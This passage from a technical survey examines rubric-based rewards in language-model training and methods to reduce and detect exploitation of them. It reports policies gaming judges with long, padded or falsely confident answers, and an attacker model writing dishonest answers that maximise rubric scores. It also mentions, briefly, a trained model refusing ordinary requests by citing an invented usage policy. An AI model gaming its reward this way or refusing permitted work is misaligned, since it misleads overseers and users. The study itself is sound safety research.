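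The trained policy's answers fit this account. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues counted claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and tracked how the numbers changed within each prompt. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria correlated with the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but hardly at all with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it said more.

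This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges, and nobody in this experiment retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the incentive more directly by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how the reward changes on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Both effects are too small to distinguish from noise, since paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point. Adding correct material that no criterion called for raised the reward by 22.7 points. A flawless judge should give no credit for such material, so some of that gain probably comes from judging errors.

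### Are judges without a rubric a fair test?

Judges without a rubric have their own preferences, and the instructions in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment encouraged some of them. The "rubric-free" judges were in effect using a short generic rubric that favoured brevity. They had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same share of false claims would therefore get a lower rating. That is defensible in medicine, where a patient may act on any one of the claims.

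The results on HealthBench were more favourable. The same policy's score rose by about ten points, and although judges without a rubric still preferred the starting model, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effect with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 22.5% by weight are absence-based. That could explain a smaller gap between the two kinds of judging, but it can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on those criteria and the rubric-free judges never saw them. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

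*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal using two sets of HealthBench criteria. After training on RubricHub's medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on the detailed criteria for each prompt rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria.

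A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. It agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 versus 0.65 on the same measure). The score also fell under a more lenient judge from the training judge's family, but only from 78.0 to 69.8. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than its size.

The same researchers asked two models to compare answers in four domains without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won.

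| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges disagreed about which policy was better. The trained policy's answers were more complete but more repetitive, and DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the extra content, while GPT-5.6-luna gave more to the added length. A single judge's preference is therefore weak evidence that rubric training made answers worse. The evidence is strongest in medicine, where several judges and the physicians' consensus criteria agree. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy.

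### Rubrics that reward unsupported claims

Rubrics can fail because of the criteria they include as well as those they omit. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) examined cases in which a small model picked the wrong answer using rubrics it had written, and attributed 34.2% of the failures to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned with the task or too rigid. Such criteria can do more harm than missing ones because they may directly reward false claims.

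In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks to test whether a rubric can be exploited when every criterion is judged correctly. In each task, the model is given a fixed set of documents and asked for a firm conclusion that they can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why they can't.

One task concerns ivermectin, a drug that some people promoted against COVID-19. The task's documents come from a 2022 review that found no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. The task is to give, without hedging, a single probability to one decimal place that the drug prevents the outcomes in question. Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric that gave 15 points for a single number, 15 for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for putting the probability of prevention at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed.

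A lack of trials does not show that a drug has no effect. But the judge, applying the rubric as written, gave a score of 100 to an answer of 0.0% and 36 to an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no basis for a probability.

The full test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents.
2. Claude Opus 5, acting as the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximise the score, whether or not it is honest.
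3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. A checking model, also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with a certificate listing what an honest answer must and must not claim. The rubric writer never sees the certificate.

Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks and eleven rubric-writing models, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Rubrics were exploited most often on questions with insufficient evidence, where the rate for three Claude models was 52–60%. None of those three models' rubrics were exploited on questions with a false premise.

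On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging had a rate of 64%, and seven of the eleven models had higher rates. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. Instructing the rubric writers to reward faithful use of evidence lowered Sonnet 5's rate from 67% to 49% and Opus 5's from 36% to 22%. Rubrics written directly from the certificates had no exploited cases, so better rubrics are possible for these tasks. This result doesn't confirm that the certificates are right, because the checking model used them too.

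The rates also depend heavily on the checking model. The team kept 45 rubrics, the attackers' answers and all the scores fixed, and changed only the model that looked for violations. Claude Opus 5 found exploitation in 33.3% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66.7% and GPT-5.6-sol in 75.6%. The other two models also flagged all 15 of the cases that Claude flagged. A benchmark author had earlier agreed with Claude's verdict on 38 of 40 answers, but those were different answers, so this doesn't settle which checker is right here. The 8–26% range comes from one checker, so another might report much higher rates.

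No policy was trained on these rubrics, and the attacker could read the rubric, which a policy cannot do. A gentler test used 18 of the difficult tasks. A model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each, and the judge picked the one with the highest rubric score. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the judge never picked a dishonest one. This result shows that a rubric can improve the choice among ordinary answers even if a determined attacker can exploit it. It does not show that the rubrics would be safe in training, because choosing the best of five answers applies far less pressure than hundreds of training steps.

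### Adding negative criteria

If rubrics give too little weight to errors, the obvious fix is to add criteria that penalise them. Some evidence suggests that such criteria help a judge choose between existing answers. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared rubric scores with human choices on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets. Agreement was 79.3% with the full rubric, 72.8% without its negative criteria and 68.7% with no rubric. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement more than removing any other component, while giving all criteria equal weight lowered it by only 0.3 points.

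*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a policy trained with a reward based on whether an answer's content is necessary and factually correct. It was evaluated on the same five dimensions that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Compared with a policy trained to cover a rubric's items, it scored 2.64 points higher on conciseness, 1.30 on relevance and 0.76 on factual correctness, with about the same completeness. These gains support the idea that rewarding coverage alone causes the damage, but the evaluation measured much the same qualities as the reward.

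Negative criteria require the rubric writer to predict what will go wrong, and an answer can be wrong in far more ways than any list could cover. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" avoids this, but then the judge must know enough to recognise every error. Negative criteria also take extra work to write, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason to leave the rubric as it is and change how training uses it.

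Putting too much weight on the absence of faults creates a different exploit. An empty answer has no faults, so if half of a rubric's weight rewarded their absence, a policy could earn 0.5 by writing nothing.

In a weighted total, a policy can also offset a penalty by collecting points elsewhere, as the long answer did in the invented example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a revised medical rubric that tripled the weight of critical items, removed duplicates and formatting items, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into penalties. The score on the physicians' consensus criteria was 25.3 with the revised rubric and 26.0 with the original.

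Grouping the criteria worked better. ProRubric divides each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care, so extra material within the group can't compensate for missing the main decision. The consensus score rose to 36.8, and the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 32.1 to 35.0.

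Most of this improvement came from the grouping. Grouped criteria with the original wording and no failure clauses reached 34.9. Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered its score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. None of these policies returned to the untrained model's score of 54.1, and ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. An answer can still offset failure in one group with points from another.

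Adding one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the ordinary rubric's consensus score from 26.0 to 34.2 and ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1. However, the added criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria check. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of untrained answers that had failed the criterion and considered 52% of the failures unwarranted. Adding detail to an answer affected the judgment on this criterion much more than removing its key sentence did, so the criterion acted largely as a penalty on length.

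### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's weaknesses by attacking it before training begins. (A different team developed *Rubric Dropout*.) The RubricArmor system starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the prompt alone, then repeatedly attacks and repairs it.

In the attack, a model writes an answer $y$ that should meet every criterion of the current rubric $R$ while failing the task in some important way. It also describes the defect. A separate judge checks whether $y$ really gets full marks. If so, another model, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the defect is present and serious. The attack succeeds only if both conditions hold:

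$$s(y;R)=1\quad\text{and}\quad q=1$$

Here $s$ is the share of criteria met, and $q$ is 1 if the quality check confirms the defect.

In the repair, a model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones. The judge scores the same answer again under the revised rubric $R'$. A reviewing model then checks that the new criterion catches the confirmed defect, that valid alternative answers can still pass and that the other requirements remain intact. The system accepts the revision only if

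$$s(y;R')<1\quad\text{and}\quad b=1$$

where $b$ is 1 if the reviewer approves. It keeps a record of past attacks and repairs, and stops after seven rounds or after three in a row without an accepted change.

In one example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check for the location. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one passes. The repaired criterion includes the correct meaning.

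The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Average accuracy was 77.1% with RubricArmor's rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the initial rubrics and 74.0% with Zhang and colleagues' method of comparing strong answers. It was important for the attacker to write complete answers with deliberate flaws. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without deliberate flaws. The repairs mostly changed criteria instead of adding them, and on one group of tests the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

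The team then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from real conversations. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table's score for HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, is the average across five aspects of quality.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | HealthBench-Hard |
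|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 28.9 |
| Initial rubrics | 32.9% | 30.2% | 29.6 |
| Refined by comparing strong answers | 40.0% | 31.9% | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 32.2 |

Comparing strong answers gave a slightly higher raw win rate, but RubricArmor did better after adjustment for length. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence that their rubrics reduce reward hacking. It is indirect because they did not measure whether the training reward and a reference judge's score diverged during training. They also report no repeated training runs, and some margins are small. With Qwen3-4B, for example, RubricArmor's adjusted win rate was 42.4%, against 42.2% for a simpler checklist method.

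On HealthBench-Hard, RubricArmor made less progress on false claims than one might expect from a method that searches for errors. It raised accuracy by 2.4 points and completeness by 4.8 for the policy in the table. A competing checklist method produced a more accurate policy, scoring 24.8 to RubricArmor's 23.8. RubricArmor also raised the communication score by 3.6 points, while comparing strong answers lowered it by 1.5.

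The system requires many model calls for every prompt, although more than half of the prompts stopped early and the calls are made only once, before training. A more basic weakness is that the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by default, writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects and repairs them. If that model infers a probability of 0.0% from a lack of trials, it may never flag the ivermectin answer as a failure. The attacker must also predict before training which flawed answers a policy will learn to write.

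## Does changing the rubric during training reduce exploitation?

Even if a rubric is refined or attacked before training, its criteria stay fixed during training. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the rubric a stable target. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", are templates that recur across prompts. If opening with a tidy bulleted summary earns credit for being well-organized, every later training step reinforces that habit on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion.

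To measure the damage, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's responses to prompts it had not trained on. These prompts came from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a set of questions about research fields.

On the medical prompts, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. On the science prompts, the reference score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

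### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves the text of the rubric alone and changes which criteria count at each step:

1. The judge grades all 16 answers to a prompt on every criterion, as usual.
2. The program picks a random share of the criteria to ignore, for example half, but always keeps at least three.
3. It calculates the rewards of all 16 answers from the same remaining criteria.
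4. At the next step, it picks again.

Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and the full score remains available for monitoring. If $m_j$ is 1 for a criterion that counts and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward for answer $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{S_i}{Z},\qquad S_i=\sum_j m_j w_j c_{j,i},\qquad Z=\sum_j m_j w_j$$

All the answers in a group must be graded on the same selection of criteria because GRPO compares them with each other. If each answer had its own selection, answer A in the headache example could tie with the better answer B just because A's selection left out imaging, the one criterion A fails.

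A shared selection also makes $Z$ the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{S_i/Z-\mathrm{mean}(S/Z)}{\mathrm{std}(S/Z)}=\frac{S_i-\mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Suppose the program keeps the diagnosis (3 points), imaging (2) and layout (1) criteria. A earns 4 of the 6 points, while B and C earn all 6. The advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, the same as with the full rubric. Dividing the scores by 10 instead of 6 would not change them.

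If the selection leaves out the imaging criterion, all three answers tie and the policy learns nothing from the group. With three of five criteria kept, this happens 40% of the time. Training therefore reinforces both C's vague "tests may be needed" and B's named scan less often.

Dropout affects narrow wins more than broad ones. Let $u_i$ be the number of points by which an answer exceeds its group's average, and let $\delta_{j,i}$ be the difference between its verdict on criterion $j$ and the group's average verdict. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

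$$\mathbb E[u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_{j,i}^2$$

The variance depends on squared contributions, so one large contribution adds more noise than several small ones with the same total. In the invented example below, each group has two answers, one 4 points ahead of the other, and $f$ is 0.5.

| | Lead comes from one criterion worth 4 | Lead comes from four criteria worth 1 each |
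|---|---|---|
| Points above the group's average, full rubric | 2 | 2 |
| Average under dropout | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation under dropout | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the lead disappears | 50% | 6% |
| Average GRPO advantage under dropout | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. They offer this as an intuition, and their variance formula describes rewards before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The last row of the table includes that division and supports a simpler explanation. Dropout reduces the leading answer's advantage, which would otherwise be 1 in both cases, by half on average for the narrow lead and by only 6% for the broad one. This reduction may matter more than the noise, which partly averages out over a batch because each prompt gets its own selection of criteria.

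Under either explanation, dropout should do little against an artifact that gets false credit on many criteria at once, as a long, confident answer might. Dropout also weakens the incentive to meet a single decisive criterion, such as recommending an urgent scan.

### How much dropout slowed the decline

The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, well after the 8B policies had peaked.

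| Policy | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At a rate of 50%, the 8B policy gained 2.0 points on medical prompts (before rounding) and 7.0 on science prompts. No rate was consistently best for the smaller policies. In a wider range of medical runs with the 8B policy, rates from 20% to 50% all improved the score, while 60% lowered it by 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few criteria left to cover what makes an answer good.

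Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small gains are uncertain. In the one medical setting that was repeated, the 4B policy at 50% dropout, the second run averaged 23.1 instead of 26.2, about the same as with no dropout. Variation of that size could account for every medical gain in the table. The 8B policy's science gains of more than 6 points are harder to attribute to chance.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the science policy peaked slightly higher than the baseline, at 69.8%, and then fell 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The medical peaks were almost identical, so dropout would have helped a developer very little if they stopped medical training at the best checkpoint. The policies trained with dropout stayed ahead when the team extended training to two full passes through the data.

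At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited the baseline science policy and the 50% dropout policy with similar shares of criteria (89.5% and 88.3%), but the reference judge credited the dropout policy with more (53.4%, compared with 46.0% for the baseline). The largest gains were on criteria that require substance. The share met rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for comparison criteria, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for criteria requiring an example. Even with dropout, 34.7% of all the science verdicts gave false credit.

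Yang and colleagues also compare the runs at equal levels of false credit and find that dropout still has a slightly higher reference score. They interpret this as evidence that dropout improves the trade-off rather than just delaying exploitation. But the reference score is roughly the training judge's score minus the false credit, so when false credit is equal, the comparison mostly reflects differences in the training judge's score.

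### Dropping near-duplicates together

Long rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. One RubricHub rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three concern how rare the injury becomes after about age five, and one of these requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If the program drops eight of the 16 criteria at random, it removes all three only 10% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards much the same content.

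Block Dropout drops criteria that share a requirement together. Before training, it uses a text-embedding model to convert each criterion into a vector, then groups criteria whose vectors are similar enough. It splits very large groups back into single criteria, because the criteria in them tend to share a topic without repeating a requirement. During training, it drops whole groups in random order until about half of the rubric's weight is gone. If $r$ criteria share a requirement, independent dropout removes all of them with a probability of about $f^r$, and Block Dropout does so with a probability of about $f$.

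In all six combinations of subject and model size, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout at the same rate and gave less false credit. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical setting, where the comparison uses the weaker of the two ordinary runs. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces the gain to less than one point.

### Concentrating on informative criteria

POW3R does nearly the opposite of dropout by giving more weight to criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that many important criteria don't do this, so they provide no training signal at that moment. POW3R keeps the original weights for evaluation. In their experiments, it beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

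In Yang and colleagues' medical test, however, POW3R did worse than the unchanged baseline. Its late reference score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the baseline, and its share of false credit was 42.2%, compared with 40.4%. Yang and colleagues suspect that reweighting puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. If the judge credits a vague phrase that appears in half of a group's answers, that criterion separates the answers as much as possible, so POW3R gives it extra weight.

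Faster learning could also explain the result, because a method that learns faster will be further into over-optimization by step 600. POW3R's best checkpoint scored 31.0%, almost the same as the baseline's, and the gap appeared only after the peak. The test also consisted of only one run and used a simplified version of POW3R, without its balancing between categories of criteria or its smoothing over time.

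In a later comparison, Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the share of criteria met. Yang and colleagues' result is based on a stricter judge's scores, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Adding criteria from the policy's own answers

Dropout and POW3R can only use criteria written before training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria at every step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from either the starting model or the previous step's policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria, with instructions to separate helpful answers from ones that game the system. OnlineRubrics then removes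 duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric before the policy's next update.

The mathematical argument for doing this treats the true reward as a weighted sum over the rubric's criteria and some missing ones. Writing $g$ for the direction in which each reward pushes the policy, and $w_{\text{missing}}$ for the weights of the missing criteria,

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1$$

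The less weight is missing, the smaller the possible error. The bound assumes that the judge grades correctly, and it guarantees an improvement only if the added criteria belong to the true reward.

An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how adding criteria during training can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they present as a strength that the fixed rubric misses. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that sentence would teach the policy a false claim. A policy trained on a fixed rubric can exploit only the existing criteria, whereas here a feature of the policy's own answers can become a new criterion if o3-mini mistakes it for a strength.

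The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared several ways of extending the rubric.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus the same general requirements on every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
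| Plus OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by about eight points, but adjusting for length reduces the gain to between 2.4 and 3.5 points. After that adjustment, the general requirements, which never change, did about as well as one of the two online versions. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, also rose from 36.2% to as much as 38.1%. Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure false credit, so the better answers on several benchmarks aren't direct evidence of less exploitation.

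### Criteria backed by search

A criterion writer that looks up evidence is less likely to reward a false claim. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 used search results to write criteria for most prompts, and these criteria applied throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 also read the policy's answers to a prompt and the material retrieved for them, then wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful findings that the rubric lacked, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.

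A language model with search access checked the criteria that made specific factual claims. It rated all of the criteria written during training as correct, compared with 94% of those written without search.

In a demonstration on a single prompt requesting a survey paper, some of the policy's answers unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 detected this and added a penalty for irrelevant code, a criterion that would have been hard to anticipate when writing the original rubric. The code then became rarer.

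Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but the evolving criteria account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison, using only the initial search-based criteria lowered the average by at most 2 points, though the gap widened as training went on.

To keep the rubric short, the program deletes any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps those whose scores vary most. Selecting criteria by how much their scores vary can favour those that the judge applies inconsistently. It can also remove a penalty that has worked. Once no answer contains stray code, all the answers score the same on the penalty for it, so the program deletes that penalty. Stray code could then return until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

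Changing the criteria also makes the training score harder to interpret, since a score of 0.7 at step 1,000 may reflect different requirements from a score of 0.7 at step 100. Shao and colleagues found that higher training reward did not always come with better benchmark results.

### Retraining the rubric writer

In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, the model that writes the criteria is not trained on the results. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and WeChat, describes a system that trains this model too, alternating between two stages. In the first, the policy stays fixed while the rubric writer is trained on the policy's current answers. In the second, the rubric writer stays fixed and writes a new rubric for each group of answers, which a separate judge applies to train the policy.

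The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that split the group. If a share $\bar v_j$ of the answers meets criterion $j$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{split}}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\bar v_j(1-\bar v_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A criterion that four of eight answers meet adds 0.25 to the rubric writer's reward before weighting, one that seven meet adds 0.11, and one that all eight meet adds nothing. Reversing every verdict would leave the reward unchanged, so the rubric writer could earn just as much with criteria that favour the worse answers or separate the answers by something trivial.

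To prevent this, the system adds a second reward based on prompts that each have seven already ranked answers. The rubric writer sees only the policy's current answers, but the judge also applies the writer's criteria to the ranked ones, and the reward is higher when the scores reproduce the ranking. Removing this check lowered the rubric writer's average accuracy on fixed answers only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for splitting lowered it to 52.7%. The small drop from removing the check is weak evidence that the check is unnecessary, because accuracy on fixed answers has repeatedly failed to predict what happens in training.

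Qwen3-8B trained with DynamicRubric had an AlpacaEval win rate of 67.1%, compared with 58.5% when trained with fixed rubrics from the much larger Qwen3-235B. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 21.0 and 15.7. In a second round, a rubric writer retrained on the improved policy's answers produced larger gains than the first-round writer on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. The experiments did not track false credit, and the results are not adjusted for length.

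WeChat now uses a model trained this way for all the AI answers in its search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, total searches, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose by statistically significant amounts, but the company keeps the amounts confidential. More searches and more time could mean that people found the answers useful, or that they had to keep looking.

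Shan and Shao warn that updating a rubric and a policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. A rubric writer rewarded for telling answers apart is especially likely to drift late in training, when the answers are nearly alike and the remaining differences may be trivial. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by checking why the scores in a group of answers are close. If the answers differ but the rubric fails to separate them, their system saves the case for training the rubric writer. If the answers have become too similar, it leaves the group out of the policy's update.

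Two similarly named systems differ in how much they hold fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a rubric writer and a policy that train against each other within every step, without outside supervision. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model writes both the answers and the new criteria, but the original criteria still count, and the judge and the model that checks new criteria stay fixed. These fixed parts limit how far the standard can drift, but the model being trained can keep exploiting any flaw in them.

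## How can exploitation be detected while training is running?

None of the remedies so far rules out exploitation, so developers also need to detect it before a run ends. They can't use the training reward for this, because real improvement and false credit both raise it. In seven medical runs with Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues recorded training rewards between 97.3% and 98.0% late in the runs, while the reference judge's scores on new prompts ranged from 27.0% to 30.1%. The run with the highest training reward ranked fifth of the seven by reference score.

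Scoring new prompts with the training judge doesn't help detect exploitation either. In each of Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, that judge's score on the test prompts peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference panel's score had peaked about 200 steps earlier.

### Grading with a second judge

The most direct check is to have a reference judge grade the same answers as the training judge. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps in their dropout experiments. Without dropout, the gap between the two judges' scores on HealthBench-Hard grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

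A widening gap between the two judges' scores doesn't prove exploitation. Suppose the training judge is always right and the reference judge credits only half of the criteria an answer meets. If the policy improves from meeting 40% of the criteria to meeting 80%, the training judge's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the reference judge's from 0.2 to 0.4. The gap doubles even though the policy has exploited nothing.

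A reference score that falls while the training judge's score rises is stronger evidence of exploitation. A constant error in either judge can't cause this, because it shifts the whole curve without changing its direction, but an error that changes with the policy's style can. For example, quality might rise from 0.60 to 0.65 while the answers also get longer. If the reference judge penalizes long answers, its error could go from −0.05 to −0.15, and its score would fall from 0.55 to 0.50. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked which criteria received false credit and read answers from late in training. They found repeated headers and placeholder lists, which point to exploitation rather than a reference judge that had become too harsh.

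*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to choose a checkpoint. The team trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the training judge. The training judge's score kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's score began to diverge from it around step 120, so the team kept the checkpoint from step 100.

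Both judges also recorded which of seven general guidelines each plan violated, and these records showed where the judges disagreed. As training went on, the training judge rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less efficient. Machine-learning experts later preferred the step-100 plans to the starting model's in 70% of comparisons but found them more feasible in only 36%, which supports Claude's assessment. The experts saw no plans from later checkpoints, so the study doesn't show how much better the step-100 plans were than later ones.

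Monitoring is affordable even with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. On a medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues checked only about 6,000 answers (300 prompts at each of about 20 checkpoints), compared with about a million in training. At 20 times the price, a single reference judge would add roughly 12% to the cost of judging such a run.

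The developer of a frontier model may have no stronger judge to use. Goel and colleagues say human experts would then have to do the checking. Their experts needed 225 hours to compare plans for 100 research goals, so people could not repeat such a study every 20 training steps.

The reference judge may also share the training judge's weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, both judges' scores rose while the model refused ordinary requests by citing a usage policy it had invented. Agreement between the two scores is therefore only weak evidence against exploitation, especially if the training judge learned from the reference judge, as it did in those runs.

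### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. It compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write without it. At each checkpoint, the procedure has three steps:

1. The policy receives the rubric in its system prompt, with instructions to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
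2. The same policy computes the log-probability of each answer twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. The program averages the difference per token.

Writing $o_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$ and $\ell$ for its average log-probability per token, the self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{without}}(o_{i,j})-\ell^{\text{with}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

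with $N=300$ and $K=10$. The gap is normally negative, because an answer is more likely under the prompt that produced it. A value near zero means that the policy has learned to write the kind of answer the rubric asks for without seeing the rubric. With its sign reversed, $\Delta$ estimates the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering.

The figures below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Log-probability with rubric | Log-probability without rubric | Gap | Likelihood per token without the rubric, relative to with it |
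|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 | 74% |
| Step 200 | −0.45 | −0.57 | −0.12 | 89% |
| Step 400 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 82% |

The gap comes closest to zero at step 200 and then widens, so a developer would keep the checkpoint from step 200.

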